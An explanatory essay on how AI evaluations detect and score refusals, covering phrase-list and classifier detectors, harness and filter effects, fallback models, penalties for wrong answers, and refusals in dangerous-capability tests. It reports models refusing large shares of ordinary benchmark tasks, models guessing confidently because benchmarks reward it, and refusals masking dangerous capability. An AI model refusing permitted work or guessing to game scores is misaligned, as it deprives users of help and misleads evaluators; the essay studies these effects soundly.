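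Looking for phrases only at the start of a reply avoids some false alarms but can miss real refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, researchers read all 67 responses that their filter had flagged in one data set and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were long answers about North Korea with a listed phrase somewhere in the middle. Matching only at the start would have avoided these four errors but missed nine real refusals. The errors included the only flagged response from Gemma 3 and the only one from Mistral. Without the check, three models would have appeared to refuse, although all the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. The researchers checked only flagged responses, so the number of refusals the filter missed is unknown. The filter can miss a refusal simply because the reply uses a different form of apostrophe.

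In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse when asked to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. They counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a phrase on their list. They did not validate the labels by hand, and they expect the true refusal rates to be slightly higher than the reported ones. But their list includes "no," and some of their prompts ask whether a given person would classify a text in a certain way. A reply that starts with "No," could be an answer to that question, and counting it as a refusal would make the reported rates too high.

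Length rules are even cruder. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a single emotion while playing people of 110 nationalities, and excluded every reply longer than one word. This rule removes "I cannot answer that" and would also remove "deep sadness", but the non-word "xyklam" passes. They counted refusals separately, using a phrase list that includes "don't". The filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* flagged replies under 50 characters as well as those containing a listed phrase, but every reply that short also contained a listed phrase.

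Phrase lists can work well in a narrow field. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), a study of questions that have no valid answer, used terms such as "undefined" and "no solution" to flag replies. A review of 4,500 outputs recorded four false alarms among the 751 flagged replies. A language model did most of the reviewing and a researcher handled the uncertain cases, so this is weaker evidence than a full check by hand.

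### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier learns to recognise refusals from labelled examples. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that is told to decide whether a given response is a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared both with phrase matching on 200 responses from 32 models. Human annotators had classed 94 of them as refusals. The counts below are calculated from the study's error rates.

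| Detector | Refusals found, of 94 | Answers wrongly flagged, of 106 | Resulting refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | 47% |
| List of 31 phrases | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| Trained SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 50% |

The phrase list was nearly always right when it flagged a response, but it missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. The trained judge's refusal rate is close to the human one partly because the answers it wrongly flagged and the refusals it missed nearly cancel out. That is good enough for an overall rate, but an analyst who dropped every flagged response would lose 13 real answers and keep seven refusals. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was the most accurate method, at 94%, but the researchers chose the trained judge because the full study needed about 20,000 labels and each GPT-4o label costs money.

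These error rates do not carry over to other tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with some harmful prompts for contrast. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of these replies, and the trained classifier WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on generic data may miss the way a particular application words its refusals.

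A detector can also overcount refusals in one model and undercount them in another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured refusals by versions of Gemma on XSTest with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, and with a phrase list. LlamaGuard-3 usually gave the lower rate for fine-tuned versions. For the base model, which had no training in following instructions, LlamaGuard-3 gave 3.2% and the phrase list 0.4%. The study attributes this gap to base models not reliably using stock refusal phrases. A detector that misses a larger share of refusals in some models than in others can reverse the models' ranking.

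Language-model judges handle unusual wording better, but they may refuse to judge, as Claude Sonnet sometimes did in *JudgeSense*. For this reason, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combined phrase matching with human review instead of relying on a language-model judge.

Many of the remaining disagreements concern replies that are partly refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, annotators disagreed about responses that complied with part of a request, and WildGuard labelled these as refusals. *sudoLLM* instead instructs its judge that a reply is not a refusal if it makes any attempt at an answer. Two studies could therefore report different refusal rates for the same replies, even with perfect detectors.

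Hedged answers are also hard to label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model and a second annotator sorted 784 answers into correct, wrong and refused. They agreed on 87%. In 38 of the 102 disagreements, the Qwen model classed the answer as a refusal because it hedged, while the second annotator classed it as wrong because it made something up. An evaluator who drops refusals would discard these 38 answers under the Qwen model's labels but count them as errors under the second annotator's.

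### Refusal rates in different agent frameworks

Even with a perfect detector, the refusal rate depends on the software around the model. An agent framework, or harness, gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds the result of each step back to it. In September 2026, LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in two frameworks, Pi and Claude Code. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code.

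Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark that LatchBio tested, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so no fixed correction can convert a refusal rate from one framework to the other. The framework also affects the comparison between the two models. On the benchmarks outside biosecurity, Fable 5.1 looks more prone to refuse, relative to Opus 5, in Pi than in Claude Code.

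Some of the refusals were probably classifier blocks. On the biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost instantly, which suggested to LatchBio that a filter had stopped the request before the model began. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. By then it had written a median of about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and run a median of four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file of biological data. The framework affects what the model and any filter have seen by that point, which may explain part of the gap, although LatchBio did not test this.

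Frameworks can also change the refusal count by retrying. Inspect's standard agent retries refusals if the evaluator enables this. If a model refuses half the time at random, a single retry cuts the share of tasks that end in refusal from 50% to 25%, even though the model is the same. The fallback that LatchBio recommends to avoid losing progress on a task can also lower the count.

A refusal rate therefore describes a specific combination of model, filters, framework, retry settings and tasks. LatchBio's data support the claim that Fable 5.1 in Pi refused 49.3% of the time on SpatialBench-Verified, but not the broader claim that Fable 5.1 refuses 49.3% of spatial biology tasks.

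### Labels with more than two classes

A yes-or-no refusal label also does not record the reason for refusing. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three models 900 questions that could not be answered from the images they asked about. They sorted the replies into four classes. The replies below are invented examples for the question "What did the man in this photo have for breakfast?"

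| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answer | Commits to an answer, even a hedged one | "Probably toast." |
| Evidence-based refusal | Declines because the image or the question does not support an answer | "The photo doesn't show his breakfast." |
| Safety-based refusal | Declines because the request is unsafe or not allowed | "I'm not allowed to discuss people's private lives." |
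| Generic refusal | Declines without a clear reason | "Sorry, I can't answer that." |

An "evidence-based refusal", as they call it, is a form of abstention. A separate flag marks mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. An example is "The photo doesn't show his breakfast, but it was probably toast."

Sorting replies into classes shows changes that the total refusal rate can miss. When Suresh and colleagues put an instruction to refuse only unsafe requests before each question, the total refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its replies changed class: 6.3% went from answer to refusal, 7.9% went from refusal to answer, and the rest gave a different reason for refusing. When the instruction came after the question, the model refused 22 of the 900 harmless questions on safety grounds. Without the instruction,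 it refused none of them on those grounds.

The way mixed responses are labelled can change the refusal rate. After fine-tuning on example answers, and with an instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence, InternVL3-2B refused 897 of the 900 questions, or 99.7%. But 277 of its replies were flagged as mixed, and only three were labelled "attempted answer". At least 274 replies that attempted an answer were therefore counted as refusals, even though the written definition of an attempted answer includes replies with refusal language. Counting them as answers would lower the refusal rate to about 69%. Suresh and colleagues still found that training increased refusals when they repeated their comparisons without mixed responses, but the 99.7% figure depends on which of two applicable labels the judge, a Qwen3.5 model, assigned.

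The four classes cover only replies that a model wrote. A fuller record would have one field for where the response stopped (the model, a filter, the interface or the grader), another for the reason given, and a flag for mixed replies. In LatchBio's tests, the first field would separate requests that a filter blocked at once from those that the model declined halfway through an analysis. Evaluators also need to keep the full text of each reply so that others can relabel it with a better detector or a different rule for partial answers.

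## Scoring refusals and "I do not know" in capability benchmarks

Once every response has a label, a benchmark's operator has to turn the labels into a score. The rule for scoring refusals hardly matters for a model that answers nearly everything, but it can greatly change the rank of a model that refuses more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters on topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and on one science benchmark the model ranked second under one rule and 94th under another.

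### Three scores from one test run

Let r be the share of questions that the model refuses or a filter blocks, since benchmark operators usually count both as refusals. Let a be the model's accuracy on the questions it answers, and b a fallback model's accuracy on the rest.

| Treatment | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | (1 − r)a | How often someone who uses only this model gets a correct answer |
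| Refusals dropped | a | How accurate the model is when it answers |
| Fallback | (1 − r)a + rb | How often someone who uses both models together gets a correct answer |

In the earlier example of 72 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 refusals, r is 20% and a is 90%. If a second model answers 12 of the 20 refused questions correctly, b is 60% and the fallback score is 84%.

The fallback score is an average of a and b, weighted by the number of questions each model answered. It can't be lower than the score that counts refusals as failures. The second model's accuracy on the refused questions, b, may be far from its accuracy on the whole benchmark.

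An evaluator without a second model can assume a value for b. Assuming zero is the same as counting refusals as failures, and assuming a is the same as dropping them. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), which covers comparisons of methods that sometimes produce no result, suggests a value in between. This value is a weighted average of the method's mean result and the result of random guessing, and guessing gets more weight the more often the method failed. In the example, with four options per question, the assumed value would be 77% and the score 87%. According to the paper, many benchmark studies don't report how they handled missing results.

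### Why accuracy on answered questions does not extend to refused ones

The score a would also describe the refused questions if refusals fell at random. But filters react to content, and the content they react to may be easier or harder than the rest. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 on eight benchmarks without a fallback and reported refusals separately. Four of the benchmarks were text-only:

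| Benchmark | Refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research papers) | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis correct) | 1,115 of 1,122 | 0.36% | 67% (arithmetic: 4 of 6) |

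Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were not hard. It missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. The three comparison models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5) all got the same 215 of those 258 right. At most 36 of those 215 were questions Fable 5 answered wrongly, so at least 179 were ones it refused. The refused questions did differ in content, with 92% coming from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45% of the answered ones.

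The RareBench results show that a can mean little when r is large. Fable 5 gave only six usable answers, and four of them put the right disease first. Neither 67% (of usable answers) nor 0.36% (of all cases) is a sensible estimate of how well it diagnoses rare diseases. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt, the model answered 104 of them and got 39.4% of those right. The other models had scored between 20.9% and 27.7%, but on all the cases and with the original prompt. As they acknowledge, the 104 cases are a self-selected subset.

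They are less careful in their main conclusion, that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model once refusals are excluded. This conclusion mostly compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. On PubMedQA, Fable 5 got 81.3% of 800 questions right, while Opus 4.6 got 76.6% of 1,000 right. If Opus 4.6 got fewer than 58% of the other 200 right, it was more accurate than Fable 5 on the 800 that both answered (calculated from these figures).

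Comparing models only on questions that all of them answered is fairer because it holds the questions constant. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared judges this way whenever a task had refusals. They also reported a second figure that counted every refusal against the judge, so that a judge could not benefit by refusing.

### Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench

Refusals can outnumber answers even on a benchmark with no obvious connection to weapons. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results for Fable 5's successor on the company's professional and academic tests, run with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), 195 of 262 tasks used a fallback. The score was 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% when those 195 tasks were counted as failures.

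If each task counts once, these percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Tasks | Number | Solved (arithmetic) | Rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 42% |
| Fallback-assisted | 195 | 32 | 16% |
| All | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |

Vals AI reports a margin of 2.60 points next to the score, which fits this reading because it equals the standard error for 262 tasks counted once each.

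The three formulas therefore give 10.7%, 42% and 22.9% for one run. The 42% covers only the 67 unassisted tasks, which didn't trigger a filter or a refusal. These may be much easier or harder than the other 195, so the 42% can't be taken as the score Fable 5.1 would get on SRE Bench without its filters, and the bounds on that score are very wide.

The 16% is not a clean measurement of b either. An agent sends the model many requests during a task, and LatchBio's tests showed that a refusal can come well after the work has begun. In some of the 32 assisted successes, Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work while a fallback answered a single request, in which case 10.69% understates its performance. In others, a fallback may have done almost all the work. To separate these cases, an evaluator would need a log of which model took each step.

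The same change in scoring had much less effect elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, fallbacks assisted with 23 of 267 tasks, and the score fell from 85.02% to 79.03% when Vals AI counted those as failures. The Vals Index, a composite of several tests, fell from 67.87% to 66.85%.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Evaluators had first encountered the problem three months earlier. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic's filters screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. Anthropic's apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers would not notice it. Through the API, the interface most evaluators use, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator had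 turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

This probably explains a result that puzzled Okonkwo and colleagues. Anthropic's documentation had led them to expect refused questions to fall back to Opus 4.8, but the API listed Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refused questions. They used the API and don't mention enabling the fallback.

The model-ranking company Artificial Analysis (2026) published blended scores. It recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9 points. Anthropic had said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures don't conflict, because ordinary sessions contain fewer questions about graduate-level science than the index does.

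On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5's blended score was 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by more than 7 points. Fallback answers are unlikely to have created that lead, because on those questions Opus 4.8 is compared with itself, which if anything shrinks the gap. But in comparisons with other companies' models, fallback answers could have contributed up to 9 points.

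Vals AI ran the tests with the fallback on and also published scores that counted refusals as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names four tests that the fallback mainly affected, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th.

The fallback added 37.6 points, so it must have handled at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have handled more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 got 55.56% right by itself. Fable 5 was therefore at least 89% accurate on the questions it answered. A chemist who used Fable 5 alone through the API would have found it worse than 93 other models, though nothing in the result suggests that it had less scientific knowledge than they did. The overall Vals Index score changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most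 of the index has nothing to do with the flagged topics.

*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks by which model had worked on them. *The Batch* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through.

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
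| Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% | – | – |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

The first row is the most informative about Fable 5 itself, provided all three figures cover the same tasks. In that row, Fable 5 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 and well above Opus 4.8. However, with 35% of tasks diverted, the fallback formula gives 21.0% for all tasks instead of the published 22.0%, so the published figures probably use different sets of tasks or different weights.

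Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its release and restored access on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* describes the effect on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark. The score fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. The Observability half of the test, in which the model debugs software from its monitoring data, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the Integration half fell by 2 points.

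Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter, which sends blocked prompts to Opus 4.8 and flags more harmless debugging requests than before. That is plausible, because the score on a separate benchmark of office work hardly changed (43.6% before and 43.3% after). But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks the filter diverted, which would be direct evidence. If the filter caused the whole drop in Observability, it must have affected at least 19% of the runs, since each diverted run can reduce the number of successes by at most one. Mercor also remarks that the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis, but under blended scoring, the model that struggled may have been Opus 4.8.

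*The Batch* argues that a score without filters would describe a model the public can't use, while a score with them describes a system Anthropic can change at any time. The APEX-SWE result supports the second point, since one model name had two scores about 10 points apart within weeks. This is a good reason to date every score and record the fallback setting, but a dated blended score is still useful to someone choosing a product.

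### Keeping the denominator fixed

Dropping refusals means scoring each model on its own set of questions. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions, avoids this by calculating accuracy over a fixed set of 12,484 questions. It excludes another 93 questions for all 21 models because the health ministry had withdrawn them or published no usable answer.

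A fixed denominator means that every model is scored on the same questions, and none can raise its score by declining the hard ones. The rule also suits the paper's main analysis, in which a model answers each of 2,579 illustrated questions twice, once with the pictures and once without. Each question falls into one of four groups (right both times, right only with the pictures, right only without them, or wrong both times), and the four shares must add up to 100%. Excluding refusals could leave a question with a score in only one of the two conditions.

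The disadvantage of scoring refusals as wrong is that it treats a sensible abstention as an error. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes declined to answer when the pictures were removed. Xun and colleagues made them guess and concluded that the models had been uncertain. Some guesses on a multiple-choice exam would be right by luck, so scoring refusals as wrong lowers the score without pictures and makes the pictures look slightly more useful than they would if the models had to guess.

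*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable replies instead. Counting them as wrong would lower Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and that of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 74.3% to 73.7%. Each model has roughly 137 scored questions, so two unreadable replies can move a score by more than a point. Excluding such replies is harmless when they are rare and the paper reports them, as this one does, but it would not be harmless at the refusal rates in Okonkwo and colleagues' tests.

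### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Abstentions raise a further question, because an evaluator may want to reward them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that believes its answer has probability p of being correct can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

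if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain when it doesn't. With t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point. With t = 0.75 it costs 3, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9.

Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0. An error then carries no penalty, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. It examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. A model trained to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

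A hypothetical example with two models shows the effect on a ranking. On 100 questions, a careful model gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 40. A guessing model answers all 100 and gets 62 right and 38 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 36 | −52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −280 |

The guessing model leads only while t is below 0.2.

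Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be, and developers can argue endlessly about the right penalty. A model with accurate confidence estimates can do best at any stated threshold. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

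The paper proves mathematically what a score-maximising model should do. The claim that models keep guessing because developers pay attention to leaderboards is a separate, empirical one, which the paper supports mainly with the survey of benchmarks.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the user hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. It creates some of these questions by deleting the context from maths and science problems. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the paper also measures precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, and finds it generally high.

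Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. The training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention in a separate comparison of one model family's training stages. This is what one would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, though the evidence comes from very few models. Kirichenko and colleagues tested systems such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind the frontier, and their automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Their results are better evidence about the effects of training than about how often today's models abstain.

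### AA-Omniscience and the charge of rewarding caution

The best-known benchmark with a penalty for errors is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models, without web search, and told them to answer only if confident. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Partly correct answers and abstentions earn nothing.

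When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points and answered 36% of questions correctly. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but answered about half of all questions wrong, which works out to a score of about −10. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because of its higher accuracy, though it still gave many wrong answers.

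Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has much higher scores, although the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and subtracting its score from this implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Both Claude entries include fallback answers, so each score reflects a combination of models.

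Critics often object that this kind of scoring rewards caution over usefulness. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. They reply that no real model comes close, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. A better reply is that a model still gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. Zero was a good score in 2025 because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones, but a model that always abstained would now be 54 points behind the leader.

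The objection is stronger against any single penalty. Someone who can check an answer in seconds loses little from a bad guess and may want every plausible suggestion, while a pharmacist checking a dose needs a confidence threshold far above 50%. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider it impractical because the harms differ by user and task. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions lets readers apply their own penalty. If the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.1's score would fall from 46 to about 2, assuming it answered the same way.

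Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of errors among all responses that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly (arithmetic). The rate can also rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20 of 40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it skipped, its rate rises to 20 of 30, or 67%. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. At those weights, the higher hallucination rate would cancel most of the model's gain from higher accuracy (arithmetic).

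Scores of this kind also shift with instructions that don't change what the model knows. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to make models more or less willing to answer. A score with a small penalty for errors had a standard deviation equal to 46% of its mean, compared with 8% for their proposed Refusal Index, which measures whether a model tends to abstain on the questions it would get wrong.

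Calculating the index takes two runs. In the first, the model may abstain. In the second, it has to answer the questions it skipped, which gives its accuracy on them. The evaluator then estimates the correlation between abstaining and being wrong. The second run can't measure accuracy on questions that a safety filter blocks, because no instruction to the model will switch the filter off. The index is designed not to depend on how many questions a model answers, so it can't replace a measure of usefulness.

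### Scores missing from a leaderboard

Sometimes a model has no score on a benchmark. In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The foundation didn't want to expose its private questions to Anthropic, which required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing the questions over.

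*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. It acknowledges that the "semi-private" tasks carry some risk of leaking, since testing commercial models means sending the tasks to their developers.

A score can also be missing for practical reasons. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 30.16% at the "High" reasoning setting but shows a dash at "Max", because there was time to test only one of them. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024) lists cost, limited computing power and private systems among the other reasons for missing scores.

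Missing scores make it hard to rank models overall, because averaging the available scores favours a model that skipped the hardest test. Himmi and colleagues convert the scores on each test into ranks and fill in the missing ranks. Suppose models A, B and C finish in that order on a test that model D never took. D could belong in any of four places: DABC, ADBC, ABDC or ABCD. If all four orders count equally, the average ranks are 1.25 for A, 2.5 for B, 3.75 for C and 2.5 for D. They then combine the ranks from all the tests using a Borda count, which gives each model points for its position on each test and adds them up.

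*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes another rule, for voters who rank only some of the alternatives. If a voter ranks k of n alternatives, each of the others gets rank (k + 1 + n)/2. In the example, k is 3 and n is 4, so D gets rank 4. The formula assumes that everything unranked belongs below everything ranked. This is reasonable for a voter who lists only favourites, but it would put a model last on a test that nobody ran on it. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) calls placing missing entries last inappropriate, because it lowers a candidate's standing regardless of actual performance.

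*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) compares models in pairs without filling in missing scores. It uses only the tests that both models have taken and ranks one above the other if it wins more of them. To test this and other ranking rules, the researchers randomly deleted scores from complete leaderboards and measured how much the rankings changed. Rankings by average score, with each missing score replaced by a median, changed considerably. Because the deletions were random, the experiment can't show how well any rule works when models skip the tests they would fail.

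The right rank for a missing result depends on who caused the gap. If D's developer withheld a result because it was bad, an average rank of 2.5 rewards that decision, and last place would be closer to the truth. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to test Fable 5 because of a data retention policy that has no evident connection to how well the model reasons, so last place would be a poor guess. If a leaderboard prints a dash and the reason for it, as ARC Prize did for Opus 5, readers can treat the two cases differently.

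## Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Counting refusals as failures can make a good model look bad on an ordinary benchmark, but on a safety test it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators run two main kinds of safety test, often with similar requests. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can help with something like a cyberattack or the misuse of biology, and safeguard tests measure whether the model, with its filters in place, gives that help to people who ask.

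### The same refusal in two tests

Suppose an evaluator gives the same dangerous task to four models that differ in whether they can do it and whether they refuse.

| | Refuses | Attempts the task |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | Fails the capability test, passes the safeguard test | Passes the capability test, fails the safeguard test |
| Lacks the skill | Fails the capability test, passes the safeguard test | Fails the capability test; the safeguard result depends on the scoring rule |

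Both models that refuse get the same results, although only one of them would be dangerous if a user got past its safeguards. The model that tries but lacks the skill is hard to classify. It does no harm, but nothing stops it from trying, so a more skilled successor with the same safeguards could do serious harm.

Counting refusals as failures can greatly understate a model's capability. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses 90 of the 100, regardless of difficulty. It would complete about six, so it would score about 6% instead of 60%. A developer that requires extra security for models scoring above 20% would not require it for this model.

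### How evaluators handle refusals in capability tests

The most direct solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses because it lacks the safeguards and the training that teaches a model to refuse. Anthropic reported such a test in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities) for Claude Opus 5. The fully trained model refused tasks from a harmful influence campaign, and the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. The refusals alone could not have shown this limit, because a highly capable model could also have refused.

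Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A capability test of Fable 5.1 could therefore understate what the same model can do as Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators can check this only if the developer gives them access to the less restricted version.

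OpenAI counts refusals in its biology capability tests as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do. This suits a test meant to rule out danger, because if even the upper bound is below the danger threshold, refusals can't be hiding a dangerous capability. Counting refusals as failures gives a lower bound, which can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

An upper bound can be misleading when readers compare models. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10, and its successor answers 50 correctly and refuses 25. Counting refusals as correct gives scores of 60% and 75%, although the only clear change is that the successor refuses more. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 model, suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores. Refusal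 counts for each test would show whether that is right.

Other evaluators do not adjust scores for refusals but report refusals next to them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, gives a refusal rate for each task, based on ten runs. It counts a run as a refusal if the provider returns a refusal error, or if the model cites safety concerns and submits no answer or only part of one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, reports refusal rates and scores on two benchmarks. On Cybench, only failed runs can count as refusals, and they stay failures in the score. On BOTS v1, a refusal at any point in a run counts, even if the agent later answers correctly, so the two refusal rates are not comparable.

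*PentestEval* (2025), a test of hacking skills, reruns refused tasks and doesn't count the refusals as capability failures. This made little difference, because the models refused in only 6 of 648 runs in the stages that produce working attacks. With more refusals, the score would increasingly describe how a model performs when it complies. Researchers who test models' persuasiveness have no common rule for handling refusals, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026).

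Evaluators can also reword a test to avoid unnecessary refusals. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators guidance on this. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* accepts that evaluators measuring the upper limit of a capability may need to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. They should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The final score should come from questions that weren't used to make the adjustments, since tuning prompts to particular questions could inflate it.

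The International Network also wants evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. It advises them to read transcripts for subtle refusals that an average score would hide. It concedes that no robust method prevents unintended refusals. The guidance mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

### Attack success and over-refusal

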